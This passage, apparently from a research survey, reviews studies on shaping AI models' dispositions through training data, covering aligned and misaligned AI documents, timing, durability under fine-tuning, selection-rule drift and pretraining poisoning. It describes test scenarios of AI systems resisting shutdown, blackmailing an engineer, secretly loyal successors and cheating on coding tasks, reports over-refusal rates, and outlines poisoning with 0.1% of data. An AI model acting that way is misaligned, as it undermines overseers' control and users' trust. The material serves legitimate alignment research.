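The researchers, led by a team at Geodesic Research, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They tested the models on 4,174 questions that a language model wrote from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option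 always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown.

For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents, which include news stories, research papers and film plots, explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents. One model trained on the aligned documents, which made up about 1% of its data, and another on the misaligned ones. For a third model, the researchers filtered out the 9% of the web text that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning).

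| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. The model also improved on questions without matching documents, so it had not just memorised answers, although these questions cover similar themes to the ones with matching documents and have the same format.

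A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unchanged model's 45% reflects only a slight preference for the aligned action. The new documents made that preference strong.

The content of the documents mattered too. The researchers also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with a special name. Both worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions, possibly because most of the text in a story is about plot and scenery. Another possible reason is that the successful documents closely resembled the test. Those documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion and did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

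The difference between the models persisted after identical post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. But on the same test, the published OLMo 3 7B did so 13% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 8%, both without these documents. Other improvements to training can apparently achieve similarly low rates, so the documents might add less to a stronger model.

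### The same documents, but later

Two other models first saw the documents later in training. One saw them only during midtraining, the last 9% of its training, where they made up 1% of the text. The other saw them only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. Half of that stage was new documents and half was text from the midtraining mix. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

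| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned AI, last 1% only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
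| Misaligned AI, last 1% only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Before post-training, documents added later in training had larger effects in both directions. After post-training, the model given aligned documents throughout training did best, but the model given them only in the last 1% did almost as well, with less than a tenth as much new text. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents without repeating its pretraining.

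These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because the amount and concentration of new text also changed. The two late versions used the same 500 million tokens of documents, which made up 1% of midtraining but half of the extra stage. The extra stage may have worked better because the documents were more concentrated, rather than because they came later in training.

Some of the results are also hard to explain. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout its training behaved better than the unchanged model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result could also be an accident of one run, since they trained each version only once, at about 20,000 GPU-hours per full run. Their error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs.

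Models trained with the aligned documents averaged between 45% and 47% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% without them. The model trained on the documents throughout scored 11 points lower on each of two reasoning tests, and the two models given them late in training scored 6 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the drop the documents caused.

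Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning. For a developer interested in reweighting, the main limit is that the documents were new, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving more weight to existing text about well-behaved AI would work. There may also be too little of that text.

### Reflections from the first token

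Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model a well-defined assistant character throughout pretraining. They started with a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and manipulation. A language model wrote short first-person comments, called reflections, on ordinary web documents, citing the relevant articles. They inserted each one at a random point in its document, after a marker for the assistant. About 10% of documents contained a reflection, but the reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up just 0.55% of the training text.

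The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had the reflections in its training data throughout pretraining, one had them only in the final stage, and one had them in both. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with responses written in the new persona.

The model with reflections throughout training correctly answered 67% of four-option questions about the constitution, compared with 55% for an ordinary model. The researchers also tested the models on two-option dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model with reflections throughout chose risky actions 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the model that saw reflections only at the end. Seeing reflections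 only at the end did not help on the dilemmas and barely helped on the constitution questions.

For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), adding reflections late in training worked at least as well as adding them throughout. The best time to add them therefore depended on the behaviour.

Starting early improved results on the dilemmas by only about 4 points in a smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale. They may be right, but they tested only two scales, and their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. If the benefit does grow with scale, a developer who runs a small pilot could give up on an intervention that would work in a larger model.

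The effect also depended on the responses used in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model with reflections throughout chose risky actions only 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model. The large gap appeared after fine-tuning on responses in the persona's character, but not after fine-tuning on the original responses to the same prompts. Fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call "persona binding".

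### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, starting early was at least as good as starting late once post-training was complete, except for jailbreaks. Documents added later had the largest effects in *Alignment Pretraining* only before post-training. The results differ for midtraining alone, which reduced misaligned choices from 35% to 24% in one study but did not reduce risky choices in the other.

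One likely reason is how closely the new text resembled the test. The Geodesic team wrote thousands of documents about the same decisions that appeared in most of its test questions. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, and the test dilemmas came from another group's benchmark. Adding data late in training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of situation, but the model may need longer to learn to apply general principles to new situations.

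The late stages also differed in which text the models trained on. The Geodesic models trained on complete documents. In the late version of Minder and colleagues' experiment, the model read each document again but trained only on the reflection. One of their small-scale tests suggests this difference could matter. When a model saw reflections from the start but did not train on the text of the harmful documents around them, its constitution score was close to an ordinary model's. The comparison is imperfect because that model never trained on those documents, whereas the late version had already trained on them once.

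Testing each team's models on the other team's questions could start to resolve the disagreement. This would need no new training, because both teams have released their models and test questions. If the Geodesic models with late documents also did well on the drug-trial dilemma and similar ones, the form of the text would be a better explanation than the distance from the test.

A proper answer would require training models on both kinds of text, each added either early or late, with the same number of tokens and the same post-training. Minder and colleagues report that one 3-billion-parameter run took 6,300 GPU-hours. At three runs per combination, the 12 runs would take about 76,000 GPU-hours, or less if the late versions shared a checkpoint.

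A third study found some benefit in starting partway through. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They intervened by rewriting harmful web pages to explain the danger and turning the worst ones into requests with refusals. In one version, they also tagged harmful text. The intervention began at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Until it began, the models trained only on safe text.

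With ordinary sampling, starting the intervention after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models, before and after instruction tuning. Starting after 20% also preserved safety best when the models were later fine-tuned on maths. With a search method that uses the tags to discard risky continuations, starting at the beginning usually worked best. Models trained without the intervention were the least safe before instruction tuning, even though they had trained only on safe text.

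Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, so this experiment doesn't isolate timing either. But the amount alone can't explain the results, because the models that saw safety data from the beginning of training saw the most and were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

### How influence changes during training

Timing could matter because an example's influence depends on what the model has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. In the first stage, training on the dog example helps it predict a sparrow's features, because both are animals. In the second stage, the same example makes those predictions worse. Retraining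 without the dog example confirmed the pattern.

Their explanation uses the covariance formula described earlier, influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, f), which compares many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose that the model is in the middle of learning something. A share p of the copies still work in the old way, and the rest work in the new way. The influence of an example is then the average influence within the two groups, plus

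p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)(f₂ − f₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average losses on the example in the old and new groups, and f₁ and f₂ are the average behaviour scores. Suppose the new way of working lowers the loss on the example by 1 and raises the behaviour score by 1. The extra term is 0.25 when half of the copies have changed, but only about 0.01 when 1% or 99% have. Influence can therefore spike while the model is learning the behaviour and fall again afterwards. If the new way of working instead raises the loss on the example, the extra term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

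Lee and colleagues found similar changes in a language model with 14 million parameters. Early on, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa. Later, as the model learned to tell them apart, training on one kind made it worse at predicting the other.

They also reweighted data at different times while training a small language model from scratch, to improve its ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Upweighting examples of such patterns sped up learning significantly more when the ability was beginning to form than it did earlier. This is reweighting in the strict sense, but it targeted a basic language skill, and nobody has shown that timing matters in the same way for honesty or caution.

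If dispositions do behave this way, scores from the finished model could be a poor guide to when to add data. An example that was important halfway through training might have no influence at the end. Methods that add up an example's influence over the whole run can hide when it matters, because a helpful effect early on can cancel a harmful one later. A developer would need scores from several checkpoints to choose a time.

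### Data order and upsampling at the end

A developer can also change the order of the data without adding or removing anything. Researchers call such an ordering a curriculum. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorts examples by their estimated influence. It tested several curricula on small training sets, and the best results beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa models and up to 4.6 points for Llama models. Matlin and colleagues describe the wider record of influence-based selection as a mix of gains and losses. This work measured general performance, so it is weak evidence about dispositions.

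A 2024 paper by Blakeney and colleagues reported that raising the share of useful data for particular subject areas near the end of pretraining improved performance. This is now routine in midtraining. Matlin and colleagues recommend testing whether data is useful with a short trial at the end of training before committing to a larger run.

By contrast, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises adding specialised data as early as possible. It finds that developers who only fine-tune on the data need a larger model to match the performance they could get by including it in pretraining. A developer can follow both recommendations by using the short trial to test whether the data helps, then including it from the start of the full run. But a trial late in training can miss a benefit that requires early exposure, as happened when Minder and colleagues added reflections late.

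### How many times to repeat a document

The training stage also determines how often a small set of documents has to appear. Suppose a developer has 50 million tokens of text about AI systems that admit mistakes and wants that text to make up 1% of the data.

| Stage | Tokens in the stage | Copies needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion | 100 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | 10 |
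| Short final stage | 1 billion | 0.2 |

In the final stage, even a share of 50%, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, would need only 10 copies.

Repeating data a hundred times is risky, since that many copies badly damaged the model that Hernandez described in 2022. The copies made up 10% of the data there, so a 1% share would probably do less harm. The maths data stopped helping much after about ten copies. Together, these results suggest ten copies as a cautious limit in pretraining, but neither result concerned dispositions. Repetition can teach a disposition, as the repeated bad advice in Paulo and colleagues' work did.

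*The Finetuner's Fallacy* offers a way to estimate the limit for a particular dataset. It splits the loss on held-out text into the training loss, which falls as training continues, and the gap between training and held-out loss, which grows as the model overfits. In simplified form,

held-out loss = A·D⁻ᵃ + B·Dᵇ

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are positive constants that the developer fits to a few small runs. The loss is lowest at

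D = (aA / bB)^(1/(a + b))

Training past this point makes the model worse on new text of the same kind. The best point for a disposition could be different, so the developer should track the disposition as well.

Mixing in ordinary text reduces the harm. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes how a model that trains only on a small set soon overfits and forgets some of its pretraining. If each example instead comes from the pretraining data with probability p, the average loss becomes

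(1 − p) × loss on the small set + p × loss on pretraining data

The second term penalises forgetting. The Geodesic team's final stage had this form, with p equal to one half.

Writing more documents avoids the need to repeat them. The Geodesic team generated enough text to use each document about once, so its results don't show what would happen if a developer repeated a small set ten times. Minder and colleagues used a corpus that contained some documents two to seven times, because its developers had upsampled high-quality text. Minder's team wrote a new reflection for each copy, so the model trained on the same document with different comments.

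Being too selective can also force more repetition. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on unfiltered web text overtook models trained on a filtered subset once the subset had to be repeated. A developer with only a few excellent documents may do better with a larger set of good ones.

### Choosing a stage

A reasonable rule is to add or repeat data at the latest stage where the change survives post-training and works on unfamiliar tests. Late changes take much less compute (the Geodesic team's final stage was less than 0.2% as long as its full pretraining and midtraining) and need fewer copies of each document.

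For behaviour tied to recognisable requests, such as refusing to help with a crime, the developer should start with fine-tuning or preference data. If the trait appears even after fine-tuning on unrelated data such as code, the developer should next try a short stage at the end of pretraining, with half of it ordinary text. A control run should replace the chosen documents with the same amount of unrelated text. The developer should compare the two models only after full post-training, which can change the result. In the Geodesic model that saw the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices rose from 1% to 15% during post-training.

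If the change works only on questions that resemble the new documents, the developer should consider adding the documents from the start of pretraining. The fine-tuning responses may also need to show the same character. Starting early is most practical for a developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway, and who can also add the documents at the end. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on reflections both throughout and at the end had most of the advantages of each approach.

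Generating the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model once. For a much larger model trained on the same amount of text, generating them would be a small part of the total compute.

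## Testing whether the change lasts

Developers usually keep training a model after changing its data, and the later training can undo the effect. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a motive during midtraining and then including a few conflicting examples in fine-tuning. Like the other studies of lasting effects, it added or replaced text instead of reweighting it, so it is indirect evidence about how long the effect of reweighting would last.

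### Two motives that fit the same examples

The models act as clerks who assign trading runs to crews in a fictional shipping world. A clerk with the first motive follows a charter by checking whether each crew is qualified and then favouring crews that have had fewer runs that year. A clerk with the second motive maximises profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter has no rule about cost, so the researchers could make the two motives agree or conflict by changing the prices.

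In one example, Kest is the only crew skilled enough for the run and, at 405 coins, also the cheapest. A clerk following the charter and a clerk maximising profit would therefore both choose Kest. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the charter would still require Kest, but the profit-maximising clerk would choose Uvara, a crew that charges 510.

Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They trained a second copy on documents about profit-maximising clerks and a control copy only on ordinary text. All three went through the same instruction tuning, followed by training on 8,192 example assignments that fit both motives. They then tested the models on assignments where the two motives conflict.

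The charter model followed the charter in 90% of the tests. The researchers then repeated the last stage, replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the motives conflict and the clerk chooses the cheapest crew. This reduced the rate to 13%. The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

| Model | Midtraining | All examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour profit |
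|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter documents | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Ordinary text | 37% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter documents | 75% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary text | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter documents | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary text | 22% | 8% |

Only 164 of the 8,192 examples distinguished between the motives, and the rest gave the models no reason to prefer either. With 32 examples per batch, about half of the batches contained at least one of the 164. The control models also moved sharply towards profit, so the fall partly reflects how quickly any model learns from clear examples. Still, the charter documents gave little protection. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences in the last column could be noise.

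More midtraining helped only slightly. After a billion tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter only 17% of the time when 164 examples favoured profit. The profit model was more resistant. When 164 examples favoured the charter, it chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and followed the charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control. Profit was still the more common choice, although Baines and colleagues describe the result as a reversal.

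The 164 profit-favouring examples also made the charter model more sensitive to price. Without them, it kept following the charter as the researchers raised the price of the crew that the charter required, but with them, it followed the charter much less often as the price rose. A test in which the required crew is cheap could therefore miss much of the change.

### Stated values and actual choices

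In ordinary conversation, the charter models trained with and without the 164 examples responded almost identically. Baines and colleagues quizzed both on the charter, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed general questions about rules and profit, such as whether to give an order to the supplier that a fairness policy favours or to a cheaper one. Both models answered the quiz accurately and endorsed following rules about equally often. But in conflicting assignments, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

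A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change. The altered model's fine-tuning examples were short replies that named a crew, so they may have changed how it makes assignments without changing how it talks about them. Its answers about its values were therefore not necessarily lies.

The researchers found a similar split after reinforcement learning. They rewarded a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 for correct assignments that fit both motives. The model with charter midtraining then followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than its control. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap had been 34 points in the paper's main text, or 20 in its full results. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

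### Rules that fine-tuning does not demonstrate

One reason to use midtraining is to influence behaviour in situations that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. The midtraining documents described all seven of the charter rules that can decide between crews, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. Even when every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, the models applied the other two inconsistently. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time with charter midtraining, compared with 19% for the control, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without worked examples.

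In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its rules. The models became less likely to use four other rules from the documents. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of those other rules fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 fine-tuning examples. None of the examples contradicted those rules, so fine-tuning can apparently weaken a behaviour that the examples simply omit.

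Meanwhile, the models solved more of the coding problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, mostly with workarounds that avoided those rules. The success rate would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the models had adopted the rules.

### Studies that report lasting effects

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more durable change. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

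That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the documents taught, while the 164 examples in the shipping experiment opposed it. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a developer can't use either to predict whether a change will last without knowing what the later training rewards.

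*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), is a closer comparison. Their method trains a model on documents about a set of values, then fine-tunes it on responses that follow those values. They reported that the documents made the model robust to opposing examples in fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with Qwen2.5-32B, using scenarios that test whether an AI agent will commit murder or move data out without permission.

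With no opposing examples, the model misbehaved 6% of the time. When the researchers rewrote only 2% of the fine-tuning responses, about 200, to oppose the values, the rate rose to 31%. When they rewrote 20%, it rose to 67%, as high as before any training on the values. The midtraining documents gave substantial protection, since without them the rate was 65% when 2% of the responses opposed the values. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and did not return to its original rate until 80% of the responses opposed the values.

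The original result may have looked more robust because the measurements started at a high rate of misbehaviour, which left less room for the model to get worse. In Li and colleagues' graph of opposing examples, the midtrained Qwen2.5 model begins at about 50% misbehaviour, but in another graph in the same paper the figure is 5%. Baines and colleagues measured 3% in the released model.

The fine-tuning data may also explain why the documents gave more protection here than in the shipping experiment. The other 98% of the responses supported the values here, whereas in the shipping experiment they supported neither motive. The number of examples supporting the intended behaviour may matter more than the number opposing it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

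### Later training on unrelated data

Unrelated training can also weaken a value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of chat examples with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction tuning. The table shows both copies' scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

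| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on chat examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The final difference is not statistically significant. The initial advantage may also have come from quantity, since the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant training tokens. But the table doesn't show that the documents' effect disappeared, because both copies had trained on animal welfare. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on animal-welfare documents with a control trained on documents about urban density. After further instruction tuning, the animal-welfare model remained more compassionate towards humans.

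*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) found that later harmless fine-tuning could also erase the behaviour taught by Model Spec Midtraining, while leaving capabilities intact. The behaviour survived better in models that had trained on the documents than in models with only the fine-tuning on values. Mixing in ordinary instructions answered by the model itself also helped, but only if they were included from the start, because adding them afterwards restored capabilities but weakened the behaviour.

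*Alignment Pretraining* found that much of the effect of training on documents about aligned AI survived fine-tuning and preference tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on the documents about aligned AI, another on the documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety data.

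On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI still did best, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst. In more realistic conversations, these two mostly scored about the same. On agent tests, such as one for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the change had lasted.

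### A test sequence

The developer should begin with a random control. If the change adds new documents, the control should add unrelated documents of similar length and format.

One of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments shows why a control is needed. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then tested it on other subjects. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed its answers 10% of the time. Adding a sentence that stated the rule raised this to 95%, but adding a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised it to 63%. Without the neutral sentence as a control, they would have credited the whole improvement to the stated rule.

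The developer should then train several pairs of models, each with one changed model and one control. Both models in a pair should use the same random seed and data order, with replacement examples in the same positions as the originals. Different pairs should use different seeds and orders. Baines and colleagues also turned off packing, which combines short examples into longer sequences, because it changes which examples share a batch.

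With n pairs, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is

t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired models, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of pairs. If s is 5 percentage points, three pairs give a margin of about 12 points, five pairs give 6, and twelve give 3. Three pairs would be enough to confirm a collapse from 90% to 13%, but not an improvement of 5 points. The repeats should include the stage where the developer changed the data, since repeating only the later stages leaves out some of the variation.

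The test prompts should be new and include situations unlike those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The test prompts should also use new layouts. Baines and colleagues wrote 100 templates for their shipping assignments and kept ten for testing.

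Some tests should require the model to act instead of asking what it would do. To test whether a model admits ignorance, for example, a developer could ask for a report that depends on a missing file and check whether the model invents the contents. The tests should also vary how much the right action interferes with completing the task, for instance by making the missing file more or less important to the report.

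The same round of tests should include capability checks. Li and colleagues did not report any for their midtrained models, and de la Fuente and Conmy later found that the models had become worse at difficult science questions. In the shipping experiment, the models' general knowledge barely changed after midtraining, but they refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

Finally, the developer should repeat all the tests after each later training stage, on both the changed models and the controls. Comparing a model only with its own earlier score can be misleading. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's preferences for particular animals shifted irregularly even during fine-tuning on neutral data. A better measure is the share of the original effect that remains:

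share remaining = (difference from control after the stage) / (difference from control before it)

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the difference for the model trained on aligned documents throughout fell from 36 points to 22 during post-training, so about 61% remained. This percentage is useful only when the difference before post-training is clearly larger than the noise.

The effect of a change can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B a final 500 million tokens of pretraining from different sources. One copy trained on text about harmful requests and how to respond to them safely, and another on ordinary web text. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two differed by about a point in refusals, capabilities and instruction following. Identical preference tuning then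 reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-text model.

The difference was consistent across three seeds, and a similar difference appeared after reinforcement learning on a maths task. The protection depended on the safety text coming last. It almost vanished when the 500 million tokens were a much smaller share of pretraining.

Preference tuning is an especially important stage to test, because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that OLMo 3's training suppressed personas mainly at that stage. If customers will fine-tune the model themselves, the developer should also test fine-tuning with a few proportions of conflicting examples, such as 0.5%, 2% and 10%, to estimate how many it takes to undo the change.

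## Changes made without disclosure

People can change a model's dispositions through its training data without telling anyone, and sometimes without knowing it. Accidental changes are easier to study because they can be a side effect of the rules developers already use to select training data and save computing time. Zeng and colleagues measured how several of these rules affect a model.

### Same model, same budget, different selection

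The experiments started with an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a pool of about 300,000 examples covering general instructions, reasoning, code, factual questions, advice and safety. Each model trained on 10% of the pool's tokens, and only the rule for selecting examples differed. One rule chose examples at random. Another favoured examples on which the current model had a high loss. A third favoured responses that scored well for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and a fourth spread the selection across different kinds of content. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its last row is for a constrained version of quality selection, explained below.

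| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy errors | TruthfulQA | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 42.1 | 184 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% | 40.2 | 202 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% | 42.8 | 207 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% | 42.6 | 189 |
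| High quality, constrained | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% | 42.9 | 190 |

Selecting training data by loss and selecting it by quality gave task scores within a point of each other, but refusal rates for harmful requests differed by 8 points. Quality selection made the model more cautious in general, so it also refused 50% more harmless requests than the model trained on random data. Loss selection was worse in both directions, with fewer refusals of harmful requests and more of harmless ones. It also made the model agree more often with false premises and leading opinions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by less than 2 points.

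Some of these differences could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues give a margin of error only for the task score. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, described earlier, often ended several points apart when only the seed differed. The 8-point gap between the loss and quality rules is therefore more convincing than the 4-point gaps between each rule and random selection.

The experiment also reweights the whole pool rather than a small part of it. It drops 90% of the data, so each remaining example counts for about ten times its original share. This is a much larger change than doubling the weight of 2.5% of a dataset, so the results are weak evidence of what doubling would do.

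### How a selection rule shifts the data

Zeng and colleagues explain these changes by the attributes of the selected examples. Let aᵢ be 1 if example i contains a refusal and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢ be the example's weight, with all N weights adding up to 1. The share of refusals in the data the model trains on is then

share after selection = share in the pool + Σ (wᵢ − 1/N) aᵢ

The last term is the attribute shift. It is positive whenever refusals get more than the average weight, even if the rule isn't based on refusals. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 examples contain refusals, and a rule selects 30,000 examples, 4,410 of which contain refusals. Examples with refusals now make up 14.7% of the training data, a shift of 4.7 percentage points.

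The ratio in this example, 1.47, comes from Zeng and colleagues, who measured it for refusal markers under quality selection. Quality selection also over-represented long answers by a factor of 1.68, which fits the model's longer answers. Under loss selection, examples that agree with the user's premise were over-represented by a factor of 1.31, which fits the rise in sycophancy.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the selected data predicts the direction of the change, but in one of their results, loss selection over-represented refusal markers by a factor of 1.25 and the model refused fewer harmful requests. Perhaps many of the extra refusals in the selected data were responses to harmless requests, which a count of refusal markers would not show. Developers can use attribute counts to decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

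### The drift audit and the constrained selector

Zeng and colleagues propose a test called Alignment Drift Auditing. The developer trains one model for each selection rule, all on the same number of tokens, and compares each with a model trained on a random selection. The audit covers helpfulness, both kinds of refusal, answer length, truthfulness, sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks, and how well the model signals uncertainty. The developer also labels the selected examples for attributes such as length, hedging and agreement with the user, to look for the cause of any differences.

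The audit combines the eight changes into a single drift score:

drift = √((Δ₁/σ₁)² + (Δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (Δ₈/σ₈)²)

Here Δ is the change in one measure and σ is that measure's standard deviation across seeds under random selection. A score of 1 would mean the combined change was about as large as the ordinary noise in a single measure. The reported scores are 0.42 for loss selection, 0.36 for quality and 0.19 for diversity.

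These scores look too small for that definition. Quality selection raised over-refusal by 4.8 points. For this change alone to add no more than 0.36 to the score, over-refusal would need a standard deviation of at least 13 points between seeds, with an average of 9.6%. That is implausible, and if it were true, the change would be well within the noise. Zeng and colleagues may have scaled the scores differently from how they define them. Either way, the separate rates are more informative than the score.

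Their constrained rule, Alignment-Aware Selection, tries to keep the benefits of quality selection without the side effects. It looks for the set of examples with the highest value of

total quality score + λ × coverage − ρ × (difference between the set's attributes and the pool's)²

where λ and ρ control how much the second and third terms matter. With a large ρ, the selected set must have nearly the same mix of refusals, long answers and other attributes as the pool. In practice, a program adds examples one at a time and marks down those with attributes that the set already over-represents.

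This kept almost all of the gain in task score and reduced the rise in over-refusal from 4.8 points to 0.9. Balancing topics alone removed about an eighth of the drift in answer length, while the full method removed three-quarters. A dataset that covers the right subjects can therefore still change how a model answers. The method also preserves any dispositions a model would learn from the existing pool, so it would not correct a pool full of flattery.

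### From accidental to deliberate

A developer could also choose a selection rule for its side effects. If a company wanted a more compliant chatbot, it could select examples by loss and truthfully report that it had done so to save computing time. The weights would be the same whether or not the company intended the effect, so even someone who had them could not determine its intent.

An undisclosed change would mislead the developer's users, businesses that build on the model, and regulators who assess it. If an employee made the change alone, it would mislead the developer too. There is a precedent with a cruder method, modifying the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a model with a modified prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed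 two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

People outside the company can't set the data weights, but they can influence how much of a particular kind of text the company collects. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. By controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data, they made models favour certain products or accept false facts, and the effect was still measurable after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They also tried to make models comply with harmful requests, but that effect did not last through the later training. The experiment added new text, so it shows what a data supplier might achieve but not what reweighting existing text would do.

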